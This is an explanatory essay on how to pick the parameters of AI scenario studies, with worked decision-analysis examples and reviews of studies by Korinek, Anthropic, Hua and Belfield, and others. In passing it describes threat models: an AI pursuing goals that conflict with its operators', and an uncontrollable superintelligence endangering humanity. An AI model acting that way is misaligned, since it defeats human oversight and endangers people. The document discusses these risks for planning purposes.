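# How to choose the parameters of an AI scenario study

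## What is a strategic parameter, and what does a scenario study do with it?

Scenario planning is a family of methods for choosing a course of action when nobody can confidently predict the future. A planner describes several plausible futures, called scenarios, and works out how each available strategy would perform in each one. A strategy that performs tolerably in all of them may be a better choice than one that performs very well in the future the planner expects but fails in the rest.

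To build the scenarios, the planner picks some features of the world that could turn out one way or another and lets them vary. Researchers who study the future of AI call these features strategic parameters. Three of them come up again and again:

- Timelines: how long it will take until transformative AI arrives, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution.
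- Takeoff speed: how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.
- Alignment difficulty: how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

A mistake about any of these can ruin a policy. A treaty that takes fifteen years to negotiate is of little use if transformative AI arrives in five.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Forecasting, the more familiar response to an uncertain future, puts a probability on a precisely worded event, such as an AI system passing a named test before a given date. Scenario planners have traditionally refused to assign probabilities. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write that planners think there are so many possible futures that we can only discuss how plausible they are.

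In early 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk from AI (human extinction, or permanent disempowerment or dystopia), proposed scenario planning for AI strategy because it thought forecasting had not worked well. Corin Katzke's *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024) argues for this approach, starting with the problems with expert opinion. When Grace and colleagues surveyed a large number of AI researchers, their answers differed so much that only a few could be near the truth, and the answers changed with the wording of the questions.

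Experienced forecasters have a different handicap, because they usually start with a base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened before, and nothing comparable to the arrival of transformative AI has happened. On Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.207. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The AI forecasts were therefore better than chance, though analysts disagreed about whether the margin was narrow, and they were worse than Metaculus forecasts on other subjects.

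In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them domain experts and some "superforecasters" with proven track records, and rewarded them for both accuracy and persuading each other. After months of debate, the two groups still had not converged on the questions about AI risk. In a smaller project by the institute, with 22 participants, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the skeptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

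The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. It finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the record gives little reason to side with either group. Participants also underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This supports Katzke's distrust of AI forecasts. It is weaker support for his remedy, because a planner writing scenarios in 2022 might not have included one with fast enough progress. Experts still disagree. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which gives early results from a three-year survey that began in the summer of 2025, reports that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but differ widely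 on their speed and scale.

Katzke does not want scenarios to replace forecasting. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but few strategies will. If strategy A works in some scenarios and strategy B in others, the planner needs forecasters to estimate which group of scenarios is more likely. The scenarios give the planner a reason to ask that question rather than many others.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper from the research organisation RAND and Metaculus by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, turns this division of labour into a procedure. A team first chooses the topic and identifies the people with a stake in it, then writes scenarios in the usual way. It breaks each scenario down into drivers (roughly, parameters), subdrivers and observable signals. It then turns the signals into questions that can be checked against later events, and keeps the ones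 whose answers would be most useful to a decision-maker. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the team uses these to update the scenarios. If the answer to a question turns out to contradict a key assumption, the team revises the breakdown. Finally, it briefs the policymakers and starts the cycle again.

### Two definitions

Katzke took the term "strategic parameter" from Matthijs Maas. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas (2023) uses it for the facts about the world that largely determine what kind of problem the governance of advanced AI is. He calls them highly decision-relevant because they determine "which interventions or solutions are appropriate, necessary, viable, or beneficial". On his account, people often disagree about what to do about AI because they hold different views of the parameters.

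Maas sorts them into three groups, and his literature review of the same year, *Advanced AI Governance*, gives many examples of each:

- Technical parameters concern the technology itself. Timelines belong here, and so does the difficulty of alignment.
- Deployment parameters concern who will build and use advanced AI. Examples are the distribution of computing power among countries and the caution of the leading developers.
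- Governance parameters concern the conditions under which rules could work, such as what the public thinks of AI and which existing laws will apply to it by default.

An earlier project by Maas shows what "decision-relevant" means in practice. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) lists fifteen approaches, the last a placeholder for any he had missed, and traces them to different assumptions about the parameters. When a reader pressed him for his own view, he described three quite different programmes and chose between them using two parameters, timelines and the chances of alignment. By default, he would spread effort over six of the approaches. If timelines were extremely short and the chances of alignment reasonably good, he would switch to writing rules for transformative AI right away and preparing for a single attempt at aligning the first such system.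 If alignment was very unlikely to succeed, he would switch to delaying or preventing the technology.

Katzke's own, shorter definition is "features of the world that act as dimensions of uncertainty relevant to AI governance". It makes explicit the uncertainty that Maas leaves mostly implied, but links parameters less closely to decisions. A scenario study needs parameters that are both uncertain and relevant to a decision. Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of expensive hardware, which matters greatly for policy, but as long as nobody doubts this, it is the same in every scenario. Nobody knows which company will reach transformative AI first, but a regulator whose rules apply equally to all companies may have no reason to care.

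### From parameters to scenarios

For example, Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, consider what the United States should do about AI and vary three things. AI progress either leads to superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself) or hits limits for an extended period. Rivals find it either easy or hard to copy a breakthrough. China either races for the most advanced systems or puts its resources elsewhere.

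Each of these three features is a parameter, and each state it can take is a value. Choosing one value for every parameter gives a configuration, which Sullivan and Feldman call a "world". A scenario is a configuration, or a group of similar ones, usually told as a story. Their World One, for instance, reads as a cross between an arms race and a space race. These are the four worlds in which superintelligence is achievable:

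| World | Copying a breakthrough | China | What Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Hard | Racing | Consider a mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows |
| Two | Hard | Not racing | Skip the mobilisation; guard the lead and slow down enough for safety work to keep up |
| Three | Easy | Racing | Keep racing, but defensively, and prepare the country to withstand AI-enabled attacks |
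| Four | Easy | Not racing | Weigh holding back, despite the risk that someone else races in secret; compete to spread American systems abroad |

Worlds One and Two differ only in the value of one parameter, China's strategy, and the advice changes from emergency mobilisation to a measured pace. Changing one parameter while holding the others fixed is the simplest way to check whether it is decision-relevant, meaning that the best option changes with it. Sullivan and Feldman think, however, that computing power, a strong scientific base, risk management and allies matter in most of their worlds, though not equally in each. A scenario study can therefore list what to do regardless and what to do only if the world turns out a certain way.

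The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of values. If a study has *k* parameters and the first has *n*₁ values, the second *n*₂, and so on, then

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ

Here that is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Adding a middle value, "somewhat hard to copy", would make it 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Adding a fourth two-value parameter instead would make it 16, and ten two-value parameters would give 1,024. These totals include any combinations whose values could not occur together.

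### Continuous or discrete, fixed or changeable

Parameters can also be continuous or discrete. Time until transformative AI is continuous, since it could be four years or eleven and a half, while the type of system that gets there first is discrete. The counting rule needs a finite number of values, so researchers must divide a continuous parameter into bands before applying the rule, and where to divide it is a judgement. Convergence Analysis, in its 2024 research agenda, takes short timelines to mean arrival within about ten years. Under that cutoff, nine years and eleven years belong to different scenarios, while eleven and fifty may share one. Sullivan and Feldman admit that each of their axes is really a spectrum, and suggest that policymakers handle the cases in between by thinking in probabilities.

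How a parameter is defined can matter as much as how its values are divided. Among the definitions of transformative AI that Maas collected, one requires a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, while another requires only the potential for practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life. If AI upended institutions but economic growth stayed ordinary, it would count as transformative under the second definition but not the first. Two researchers who expect exactly the same events could therefore give different timelines for transformative AI.

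Parameters also differ in who, if anyone, can change them. Katzke places them on a range from rigid features of the world, such as the relationship between general intelligence and agency (the tendency to pursue goals by acting), to things that people are actively working on, such as whether international AI safety standards exist. Most parameters lie somewhere between, and their place depends on the actor, since one actor may be able to change what another must take as given. In the American example, the US government can make copying harder by tightening export controls, so it partly controls the second parameter. A small country with no chip industry would have to take that parameter as given. The parameters can also affect each other. Whether China races will depend in part on how the Chinese government judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up.

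If the user of a study can set a parameter, it belongs at least partly among the strategies being compared. If the study treated it only as an uncertainty, the user would be preparing for their own decision as if someone else were going to make it.

### Threat models and theories of victory

A set of scenarios does not by itself tell the planner what counts as doing well in them. Katzke proposes two yardsticks, both concerned with existential risk. A threat model describes an existential catastrophe and the events that lead directly to it. He distinguishes four kinds:

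- Intentional: someone uses AI to release an engineered pandemic, say.
- Structural: competition drives companies or states to deploy ever more dangerous systems.
- Accidental: complex systems interact in ways nobody foresaw, as when automated trading set off a trillion-dollar stock market crash in 2010.
- Agential: an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its operators.

A theory of victory describes how humanity averts the catastrophe. Katzke and Bullock, in *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), divide it into an endgame, in which the risk is negligible and stays that way, and a strategy for getting there. They discuss three candidates: an international moratorium on AI beyond a certain threshold, a single well-controlled AI system or agency with the power to enforce safety, and a deliberate effort to keep defensive uses of AI ahead of offensive ones. They insist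 on "negligible" because small risks add up. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Katzke suspects that theories of victory are the more useful standard, because it is easier to design a strategy that reaches one outcome than one that avoids many. This advantage shrinks somewhat when the parameters vary. Katzke and Bullock want a theory of victory to hold across all plausible scenarios, and they concede that this probably makes it a set of conditionals, such as pursuing endgame A by strategy X in the first scenario and endgame B by strategy Y in the second.

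Researchers classify threat models differently, which can confuse anyone comparing studies. Maas counts them among the technical parameters. Katzke uses them to judge strategies within a scenario. The Convergence Analysis agenda treats threat models as scenarios that end in catastrophe and theories of victory as scenarios that avert it. Using four threat models as the values of a parameter multiplies the number of configurations by four, while using them to judge strategies leaves that number unchanged.

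These definitions don't determine which parameters a researcher should pick. Katzke says that the ones he mentions are far from exhaustive and that "there is no one correct or appropriate set". He adds that whether a set is appropriate depends on the scope and methods of the research, and illustrates this with published studies that use between one and twenty-six parameters. He also says that a larger scope will probably require more parameters, but he doesn't argue for this at length.

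## Why is there no single correct set of parameters?

Three arguments support Katzke's claim: a parameter's relevance depends on the decision at stake, researchers can describe the same future with different variables, and every study has to leave out most of the world. These arguments differ in strength, and there are some reasonable objections to the claim.

### Relevance depends on the decision

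Suppose the user of a study must choose among several options and can score how well each would turn out. Let *X* be a parameter, *x* one of its values and *p*(*x*) the probability of that value. Let *U*(*a*, *x*) be the average score of option *a* when *X* has the value *x*, taken over everything else the user is unsure about. Then *X* is decision-relevant if the best option depends on its value, meaning that no single option has the highest *U*(*a*, *x*) at every *x* with *p*(*x*) > 0.

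Decision analysts have a measure of how relevant a parameter is, the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI(*X*) = Σₓ *p*(*x*) · maxₐ *U*(*a*, *x*) − maxₐ Σₓ *p*(*x*) · *U*(*a*, *x*)

The first term is the average score of a user who learns the value of *X* before choosing, and the second is the average score of a user who chooses without knowing it. The difference can't be negative, because a user who learns the value is free to ignore it. It is zero exactly when one option is best at every possible value, which is when the parameter is not decision-relevant.

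Here is an invented example with two users and two parameters. AI comes either soon or late, and alignment is either easy or hard, each with 50/50 odds. The two parameters are independent.

Suppose a regulator can act now or wait. Acting scores 5, while waiting scores 2 if AI comes soon and 8 if it comes late. If alignment is hard, both options score 10 points lower. Suppose also that a laboratory can build safety techniques or gather evidence of danger. Building techniques scores 8 if alignment is easy and 1 if it is hard, while gathering evidence scores 4. If AI comes soon, both of the laboratory's options score 3 points lower.

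| | Soon, easy | Soon, hard | Late, easy | Late, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator: act now | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Regulator: wait | 2 | −8 | 8 | −2 |
| Laboratory: build safety techniques | 5 | −2 | 8 | 1 |
| Laboratory: gather evidence | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Without further information, both of the regulator's options average 0 points. If the regulator could learn the timing first, it would act if AI was coming soon, for an average of 0, and wait if it was coming late, for an average of 3. Its overall average would rise to 1.5, so learning the timing is worth 1.5 points. Learning whether alignment is easy or hard is worth nothing. The two options tie at 5 if it is easy and at −5 if it is hard, so the regulator would still average 0.

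The laboratory, by contrast, gains from learning how hard alignment is but not from learning when AI will come. Building techniques averages 3 and gathering evidence 2.5, so with no information it builds. If it learned that alignment was easy, it would still build (6.5 on average), and if it learned that alignment was hard, it would switch to gathering evidence (2.5). The average of those is 4.5, a gain of 1.5. Learning the timing would not change its choice, since building is better on average whether AI comes soon or late.

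Hard alignment lowers the score of each of the regulator's options by 10 points, far more than timing can change any of them. It is still irrelevant to the regulator's choice, because a parameter that changes every option by the same amount gives no reason to prefer one of them. This is easy to get wrong when listing parameters, since people naturally start with whatever would make the future much better or much worse.

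The result depends on which options the regulator has, even if nothing about AI itself changes. Suppose the regulator could also impose a moratorium that scores −1 whatever happens. If alignment is easy, it should ignore this option and score 5. If alignment is hard, it should impose the moratorium and lose 1 point rather than 5. Learning about alignment is now worth 2 points, more than learning about timing, which is still worth 1.5.

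It also depends on what the regulator believes. If it were 90% sure that AI would come late, it would wait, and learning the timing would be worth only 0.3. Beliefs about how the parameters are connected matter too. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of coming soon if alignment is hard and only a 20% chance if it is easy. The regulator could then use the difficulty of alignment as a clue to timing, and the clue would be worth 0.9. But the clue would be worthless again once the regulator knew the timing. So whether a parameter is worth including can depend on which others are already in the set.

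EVPI is an upper limit on what a study can gain by tracking a parameter, since real information is never perfect and sometimes arrives after the decision. Many scenario planners would also refuse to supply the probabilities it requires. The main point of this example doesn't depend on those probabilities, because the gap between the regulator's two options is the same whether alignment is easy or hard.

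I think this is the strongest of the three arguments, but it doesn't rule out a single correct set. Someone could collect every parameter relevant to anybody's decision and call that the correct set. They might also hope that, for a single decision, the parameters with a positive EVPI form a unique list.

### The same world in different variables

A scenario can usually be described in more than one way, and its parameters depend on which description the researcher chooses. For example, a researcher can describe the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level by the years it starts and ends, or by the year it starts and how long it lasts. Either pair determines the other, since the duration is the end year minus the start year.

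The two pairs still behave differently in a scenario study. Suppose the transition starts in 2030 or 2040 and ends in 2035 or 2045. One of the four combinations has it ending five years before it begins, so the researcher must discard it. If the transition instead starts in 2030 or 2040 and lasts five or fifteen years, all four combinations are possible. Start and duration can therefore be chosen independently, although they may still be correlated, for example if an early start makes a slow transition more likely. End date and duration would be a worse pair than start and duration, because a fifteen-year transition that ends in 2035 would have had to begin in 2020.

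The choice of variables also affects how many of them are relevant to a decision. For example, a government might be deciding whether to build institutions that can react within months, which is worthwhile only if the transition is short. If the study describes the transition by its start and duration, only the duration matters to this decision. If it uses the start and end instead, both matter, because the government needs both to work out the duration.

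AI researchers divide up time differently, and sometimes use the same name for different parameters. Convergence Analysis lists the parameters of several studies, including one by Korinek in which "timeline" means how long it will take to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Kilian and colleagues use "timeline" to mean how long the transition lasts once AI is capable enough.

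This alone does not prove much. The same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes from this that there is no correct temperature. Someone defending a single correct set could likewise say that start-and-end and start-and-duration are one set written in two ways.

That reply works while the parameters are continuous, but less well once a researcher divides them into a few values, as nearly every scenario study does. The two pairs then no longer contain the same information. In the example above, the first pair yields three usable scenarios, with transitions of five, fifteen and five years. The second yields four, including one that runs from 2040 to 2055 and has no counterpart in the first.

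### Every study leaves something out

The remaining candidate for a single correct set is one that includes every parameter that matters to anybody. Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded modern Bayesian decision theory, considered and rejected a very similar idea in 1954.

In Savage's theory, a decision problem has three parts: a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, and a set of acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. If the states covered everything that could bear on a person's choices, the person would have to settle on a detailed policy for their whole life before doing anything. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought people couldn't do it even when planning a picnic. They have to use what he called a small world, a problem simplified enough that they can consider every possibility before acting.

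In a passage that French (2015) quotes at length in *Cynefin*, Savage wrote, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds". He suspected that no complete set of rules was possible and that selection was a matter of judgement and experience. He added that people get a lot of practice at it and largely agree about the results.

Enlarging a small world has benefits, but getting closer to the all-inclusive set is not always better. French cites work by Bordley and Hazen showing that a world that is too small can miss correlations and make sensible preferences look irrational. But adding to a small world can also disturb what is already in it. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, considers someone who thinks one event more likely than another and reverses the ranking when new information changes the set of possibilities in view. The reversal would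 be irrational if the person had already examined every possibility. In a world too large to examine, it may be sensible, since the new information can prompt them to consider something they had neglected. Binmore's example of such a surprise is the credit crunch of 2007–2008. A researcher who adds a parameter to a study of AI may likewise have to rethink the old ones.

Level of detail raises the same problem. In the American study of eight worlds, whether China races is one parameter with two values. Another researcher could split it into the government's intentions, the spending of Chinese companies and their access to chips, and could then split each of those, with no natural place to stop. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concludes more generally that small worlds are things people construct. He sees a decision analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the real problem to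 a gambler's in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may or may not be good.

Savage's difficulty would arise even for one person with settled aims, and in public policy people also disagree about aims. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) call the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science and engineering. They argue that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy can't be correct or false the way a mathematical answer can. If they are right, there is no correct statement of the AI problem, so nobody can derive the correct parameters from one.

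Their paper includes an exception for planners who first attach "severe qualifications" to the claim that one policy is the best. Stating the scope of a study imposes such qualifications. Once a researcher has said whose decision it is, what the options are and what counts as a good outcome, some sets of parameters are better than others, though people can still dispute the scope.

This dispute is over what the systems theorist Werner Ulrich calls boundary judgements, and he offers a procedure for handling it. His *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* defines a boundary judgement as one that determines which observations and values people treat as relevant and which they leave out. Boundaries, facts and values depend on each other, so changing one is likely to change the others.

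The regulator's table, for example, gives waiting a score of 8 when AI comes late and alignment is easy, and somebody had to decide whose gains and losses to include in that score. Suppose it covered only the safety of the technology. If the regulator now decides that people who lose their jobs count as well, facts about the labour market become relevant. Waiting may score differently, and a parameter such as the speed at which companies adopt AI may start to affect the choice. The reason for adding that parameter would be a judgement about who matters, even though the addition would look like a technical improvement to the study.

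Ulrich groups his questions under four headings: where the sense of purpose comes from, who has control, whose expertise supports the claim, and what makes it legitimate. He wants people to ask each question twice, once about the boundaries a study has and once about those it ought to have. He insists that no theory or method can supply the right answers. Critics can only make the judgements explicit and compare them with alternatives. The choice must then be made through legitimate, democratic decision-making, in which experts have no special authority.

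This seems right about whose interests count but too sweeping about the rest. If the regulator's study leaves out timing, we can tell without a vote that it has failed by the regulator's own standards.

### Why do the same parameters keep coming back?

Timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty often appear as parameters in AI scenario studies, which would be odd if the right choice depended entirely on the study. Perhaps researchers are converging on the correct set.

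AI scenario studies have less in common in their choice of parameters than they seem to. Convergence Analysis sets out the parameters of four AI studies in enough detail to compare. Three of them include some measure of timing or speed, and two include something about how well safety techniques will work. No parameter appears in all four, because two of the studies have only one parameter each, and it isn't the same one. The three measures of timing also differ. Korinek's is an arrival date, Kilian's is a duration, and the third is the time AI takes to get from one benchmark to the next.

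Still, four studies is a tiny sample, and I would expect a larger one to show real recurrence. Many of these researchers work on similar questions, often about existential risk, for similar users. Similar decisions have similar relevant parameters, which would also account for the agreement that Savage noticed. Researchers also read each other and copy each other's lists. Either way, a recurring parameter is a good candidate to consider early. The invented regulator would be right to consider alignment difficulty, and to drop it as long as a moratorium was not among the options.

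### Would a shared set be better anyway?

A more practical objection is that researchers could agree on one set even if none is correct. Drivers in a country benefit from all using the same side of the road, whichever side it is. If every AI scenario study used the same parameters, readers could compare the results.

Climate research has done this with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), a set of descriptions of how societies might develop over the 21st century. If a team studying flooding and a team studying the cost of clean energy use the same pathway, they assume the same population and economic growth. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2013) gives this comparability as a reason to have a small common set of pathways.

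The pathways vary along two axes. One is how hard it would be for a society to mitigate climate change, mainly by cutting its emissions. The other is how hard it would be to adapt to the changes that happen anyway. Four pathways occupy the corners, such as high challenges to mitigation with low challenges to adaptation, and a fifth is in the middle. The later account by O'Neill et al. (2015) keeps this arrangement.

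O'Neill and colleagues describe two ways to choose the axes. A forward approach starts with a few important driving forces and combines them to see what worlds result. An inverse approach starts with the outcomes the research is about and looks for combinations of driving forces that would produce them. They began with the inverse approach because the framework was meant to explore uncertainty about mitigation, adaptation and the impacts of climate change. Only then, they turned to population, education, technology, institutions and the other forces that make mitigation and adaptation easy or hard.

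The previous generation of climate scenarios, from a special report in 2000, used the forward approach. Its axes were whether the world became more globalised or more regional, and whether it put economic growth or the environment first. Its designers mainly wanted to cover a wide range of emissions. When O'Neill and colleagues compared the new storylines with the old ones, they found counterparts for three of the four corners but not for the fourth. In that world, the main emitting regions develop low-carbon energy quickly, while other regions stay poor, unequal and badly prepared for a changing climate. A study of the range of emissions can omit this world, but it is one of the most important for a study of adaptation.

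The SSPs' purpose also determined what they leave out. They contain no new climate policies and no effects of climate change, although both will occur. O'Neill and colleagues accept that the pathways may be implausible as a result. They wanted other researchers to be able to add different policies and amounts of warming to the same background and see what difference each made.

The SSPs show that a shared set can be very useful, and also that a community has to agree on a purpose before it can choose one. Even after agreement on the axes, researchers and policymakers still needed a shared understanding of what the two kinds of challenge meant, as Rothman, Romero-Lankao and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Challenges to adaptation*. O'Neill and colleagues expected the common set to be too coarse for many users, so they proposed a basic version with minimal detail, which others could extend for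 a particular region or industry.

Another weakness of any shared set is that the people who make it don't know everything that others will use it for. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, finds a similar problem in microbiome research, where some scientists generate the data and others use them. She argues that this separation can make it unwise to judge the data by their fitness for a purpose.

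Shared parameters would not make the scores comparable, either. French points out that this problem arises even within a single study. If analysts evaluate the options separately in each scenario, nothing in Savage's theory ensures that a 6 in one scenario means the same as a 6 in another. French proposes measuring every judgement against a common scale, such as one based on a wheel of fortune that everyone accepts as fair.

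The two-level design is probably the most promising idea for AI scenario studies to borrow. Groups of studies with similar purposes would share a small common core, which each study could extend or override. A regulator and a laboratory could then share definitions of "soon" and "hard" without each having to use both parameters.

### Does this mean that any set will do?

A set of parameters can only be right for a purpose, but a researcher can't justify any set just by announcing a purpose to suit it. The philosopher Wendy Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) defines a scientific model as adequate for a purpose, in a certain type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. She means the definition to cover other tools too, so it is reasonable to apply it to a set of parameters.

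On her account, a model's adequacy depends jointly on what it represents, who uses it, by what method, in what circumstances, and for what goal. She gives the example of a model that Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to 2100. It had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, and transparent enough for the people affected to explore the options with the researchers. It also had to run fast enough to try out many policies within a five-year programme, so a more realistic model that took too long to run would have been worse for this job.

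These requirements rule out many parameter sets. Parker describes a climate model whose ocean has no internal motion. It may be fine for some purposes, but it can't be used to predict how ocean currents will change. Similarly, a study that leaves out timing can't help the invented regulator decide when to act, and saying that all sets are relative wouldn't excuse the omission. Whether a set is adequate for a given purpose is a matter of fact, though it is often hard to establish before anyone has used the set.

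More than one set of parameters usually meets the requirements. Parker imagines two scientists who want to know whether a new drug works better than an old one. One experiments on animals, and the other simulates how the drug's molecules bind. Both may get the right answer, even though their models have almost nothing in common. An evaluator also can't always judge the parts of a model separately, because an error in one part may cancel an error in another. The regulator's clue was a simple case of this, since adding timing to the set made the clue worthless.

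Parker's account can still be abused. Researchers can state a purpose so vaguely that almost any set of parameters would serve it, or choose the purpose after seeing which parameters give the answer they like. Parker does ask evaluators to specify what would count as success before they judge a model. For a scenario study, that means naming the user, the options and the outcomes that matter before choosing the parameters. Others can then add or remove a parameter and check whether the advice changes.

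## How does the scope of a study decide which parameters belong?

The scope of a scenario study has five parts, and each of them can admit or exclude parameters:

- User: whose choices the study should inform.
- Decisions: what the user could do differently.
- Outcome: what the user hopes for or fears.
- Years: how far ahead the scenarios run.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of decision one set of scenarios has to serve.

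Six studies of the future of AI, written for six different users, show how much difference this makes.

### Two users with one parameter each

In 2023 an economist and an AI company each published three scenarios built on a single parameter. They picked different parameters because they had different decisions in mind.

Korinek (2023) wrote *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* for economic policymakers, in a magazine of the International Monetary Fund. He varied when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, using three values: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five years.

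These values reflect two views of the human brain. The business-as-usual scenario assumes there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can perform, so workers whose jobs disappear can keep moving to harder ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. The two AGI scenarios assume there is a limit and that machines will eventually reach it. They differ only in how long that takes, so Korinek's one parameter covers both whether AGI will arrive and when.

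Korinek and Donghyun Suh ran the scenarios through a macroeconomic model of automation. Output follows its usual path under business as usual and grows much faster in the AGI scenarios, because a shortage of workers no longer limits it. Wages rise at first in all three, then collapse as the economy gets close to AGI. Machines replacing scarce labour cause both the faster growth and the collapse in wages, so Korinek thinks governments should be able to compensate workers out of the gains. He recommends testing tax systems and safety nets against each scenario, and perhaps introducing a small basic income that governments can increase if needed.

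The arrival date matters a great deal for these decisions, since a finance ministry has either five or 20 years to prepare. Korinek gave each scenario a probability above 10%. In the slides for JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (October 2024), he kept the parameter but changed the fastest value to three to five years.

The company was Anthropic, which trains leading AI models and does research on making them safe. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the parameter is how difficult it will be to develop advanced AI that is safe. The company divides a spectrum from very easy to impossible into three parts and works out its own job in each:

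- Optimistic: existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient. Anthropic's safety work then matters less, and it might turn to helping policymakers with misuse, automation and shifts in international power.
- Intermediate: catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic's main job is to find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them. If the problem is on the easier side, improving current techniques may be enough. If it is harder, the best bet may be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside a model.
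- Pessimistic: nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people. Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that the world doesn't build such systems.

The invented laboratory in the last section faced a simplified version of this choice. Anthropic works on better safety techniques and better ways of measuring safety, which it expects to be useful in all three scenarios, rather than picking one. It warns that a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so it wants to treat the pessimistic scenario as possible until there is enough evidence against it.

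Anthropic has no scenario for slow progress, although it admits it could be wrong to expect rapid progress. The omission is reasonable if safety research done too early keeps most of its value. For a government, introducing an expensive basic income 15 years too early would be a worse mistake, so Korinek has good reason to vary the timing of AI progress.

### The outcome of concern

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield wanted to know whether EU competition law, which deals with cartels, abuses of market power and mergers, will still work as AI advances. Convergence Analysis lists the five variables in their full paper:

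- Key inputs: whether algorithms, computing power or data matter most to progress (three values).
- Speed of development: how long AI takes to get from one benchmark to the next (three values).
- Capability: what tasks AI systems can do (three values).
- Number of actors: how many companies or states have AI of comparable capability (three values).
- Nature and relationship of the actors: whether they are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate (six values).

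That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 configurations. Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each variable separately instead of working through the configurations.

This list makes sense because the study's chosen outcome is effective enforceability. Most of it would look odd in a study of wages or of alignment. Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), an earlier version of the work, explains the term and focuses on four conditions. The conduct must fall within the law's jurisdiction, and the courts must apply the law as the legislators intended, without loopholes. Regulators must be able to detect and prove a breach, and the remedy must repair the harm.

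Each variable affects at least one of these conditions. A state that develops AI may be able to claim immunity from the law's jurisdiction. A company with very capable AI could use it to hide a cartel. If development is fast, a fine may arrive years after the company's competitors have left the market. If computing power is the main bottleneck, regulators can measure it and transfer some of it to a competitor. This is harder to do with talented staff, who can leave, or with data, which privacy law protects.

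Hua and Belfield can therefore test any further candidate by asking if it affects whether one of the four conditions holds. The difficulty of alignment doesn't, at least not directly. The technical design of the AI system, a sixth variable in the 2022 version, seems to pass the test, because a collection of separate services would be easier to monitor and break up than a single agent. The five variables of the full paper don't include it.

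The outcome also affects how a researcher divides a parameter into values. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for example, also use the number of actors, but for a different reason. Their report came out of a workshop in March 2025 for about 30 people, including Canadian security officials, hosted by the Canadian government and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, combine three parameters:

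- Capabilities gain: stall, plateau, fast, accelerating or exponential.
- Controllability: whether people can reliably control AI systems or not.
- Number of actors: many, two main ones or a single leader.

The study develops five of the 30 combinations, chosen to bring out neglected security risks. In three of the five, AI becomes superintelligent, and the other two parameters determine the danger. Two rivals with controllable superintelligence might fight a catastrophic war, while a single actor with it might establish a global tyranny. If nobody can control the superintelligence, humanity may not survive.

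The distinction between one actor and two is crucial in this study because war takes at least two sides. In 2022, Hua and Belfield chose three to five actors as their middle value because they were thinking about markets, where a few large firms behave differently from a monopoly or many small firms. A world with one American and one Chinese developer has no obvious place among their values, although both studies have a parameter called "number of actors".

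Research libraries have different concerns. ARL/CNI (2024), two North American associations of libraries and other research institutions, consulted more than 300 members before settling on a question: how to enable the full potential of AI in research and knowledge. Their goals include trustworthy data, fair access and a useful role for libraries. The two parameters that frame their four scenarios are whether society designs AI with foresight and how extensively it adopts AI and adapts to it. The associations then explore 17 further uncertainties, such as the scholarly record, digital literacy and cultural memory. A security official could ignore nearly all of these, but a library needs to include the scholarly record because it is much of the reason research libraries exist.

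### Years and breadth

When a study has a fixed end year, the natural parameter is how capable AI will be by then, rather than when AGI will arrive. The library scenarios describe 2035. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe 2030, and say that moving the date to 2027 or 2035 would only change how likely each level of capability is.

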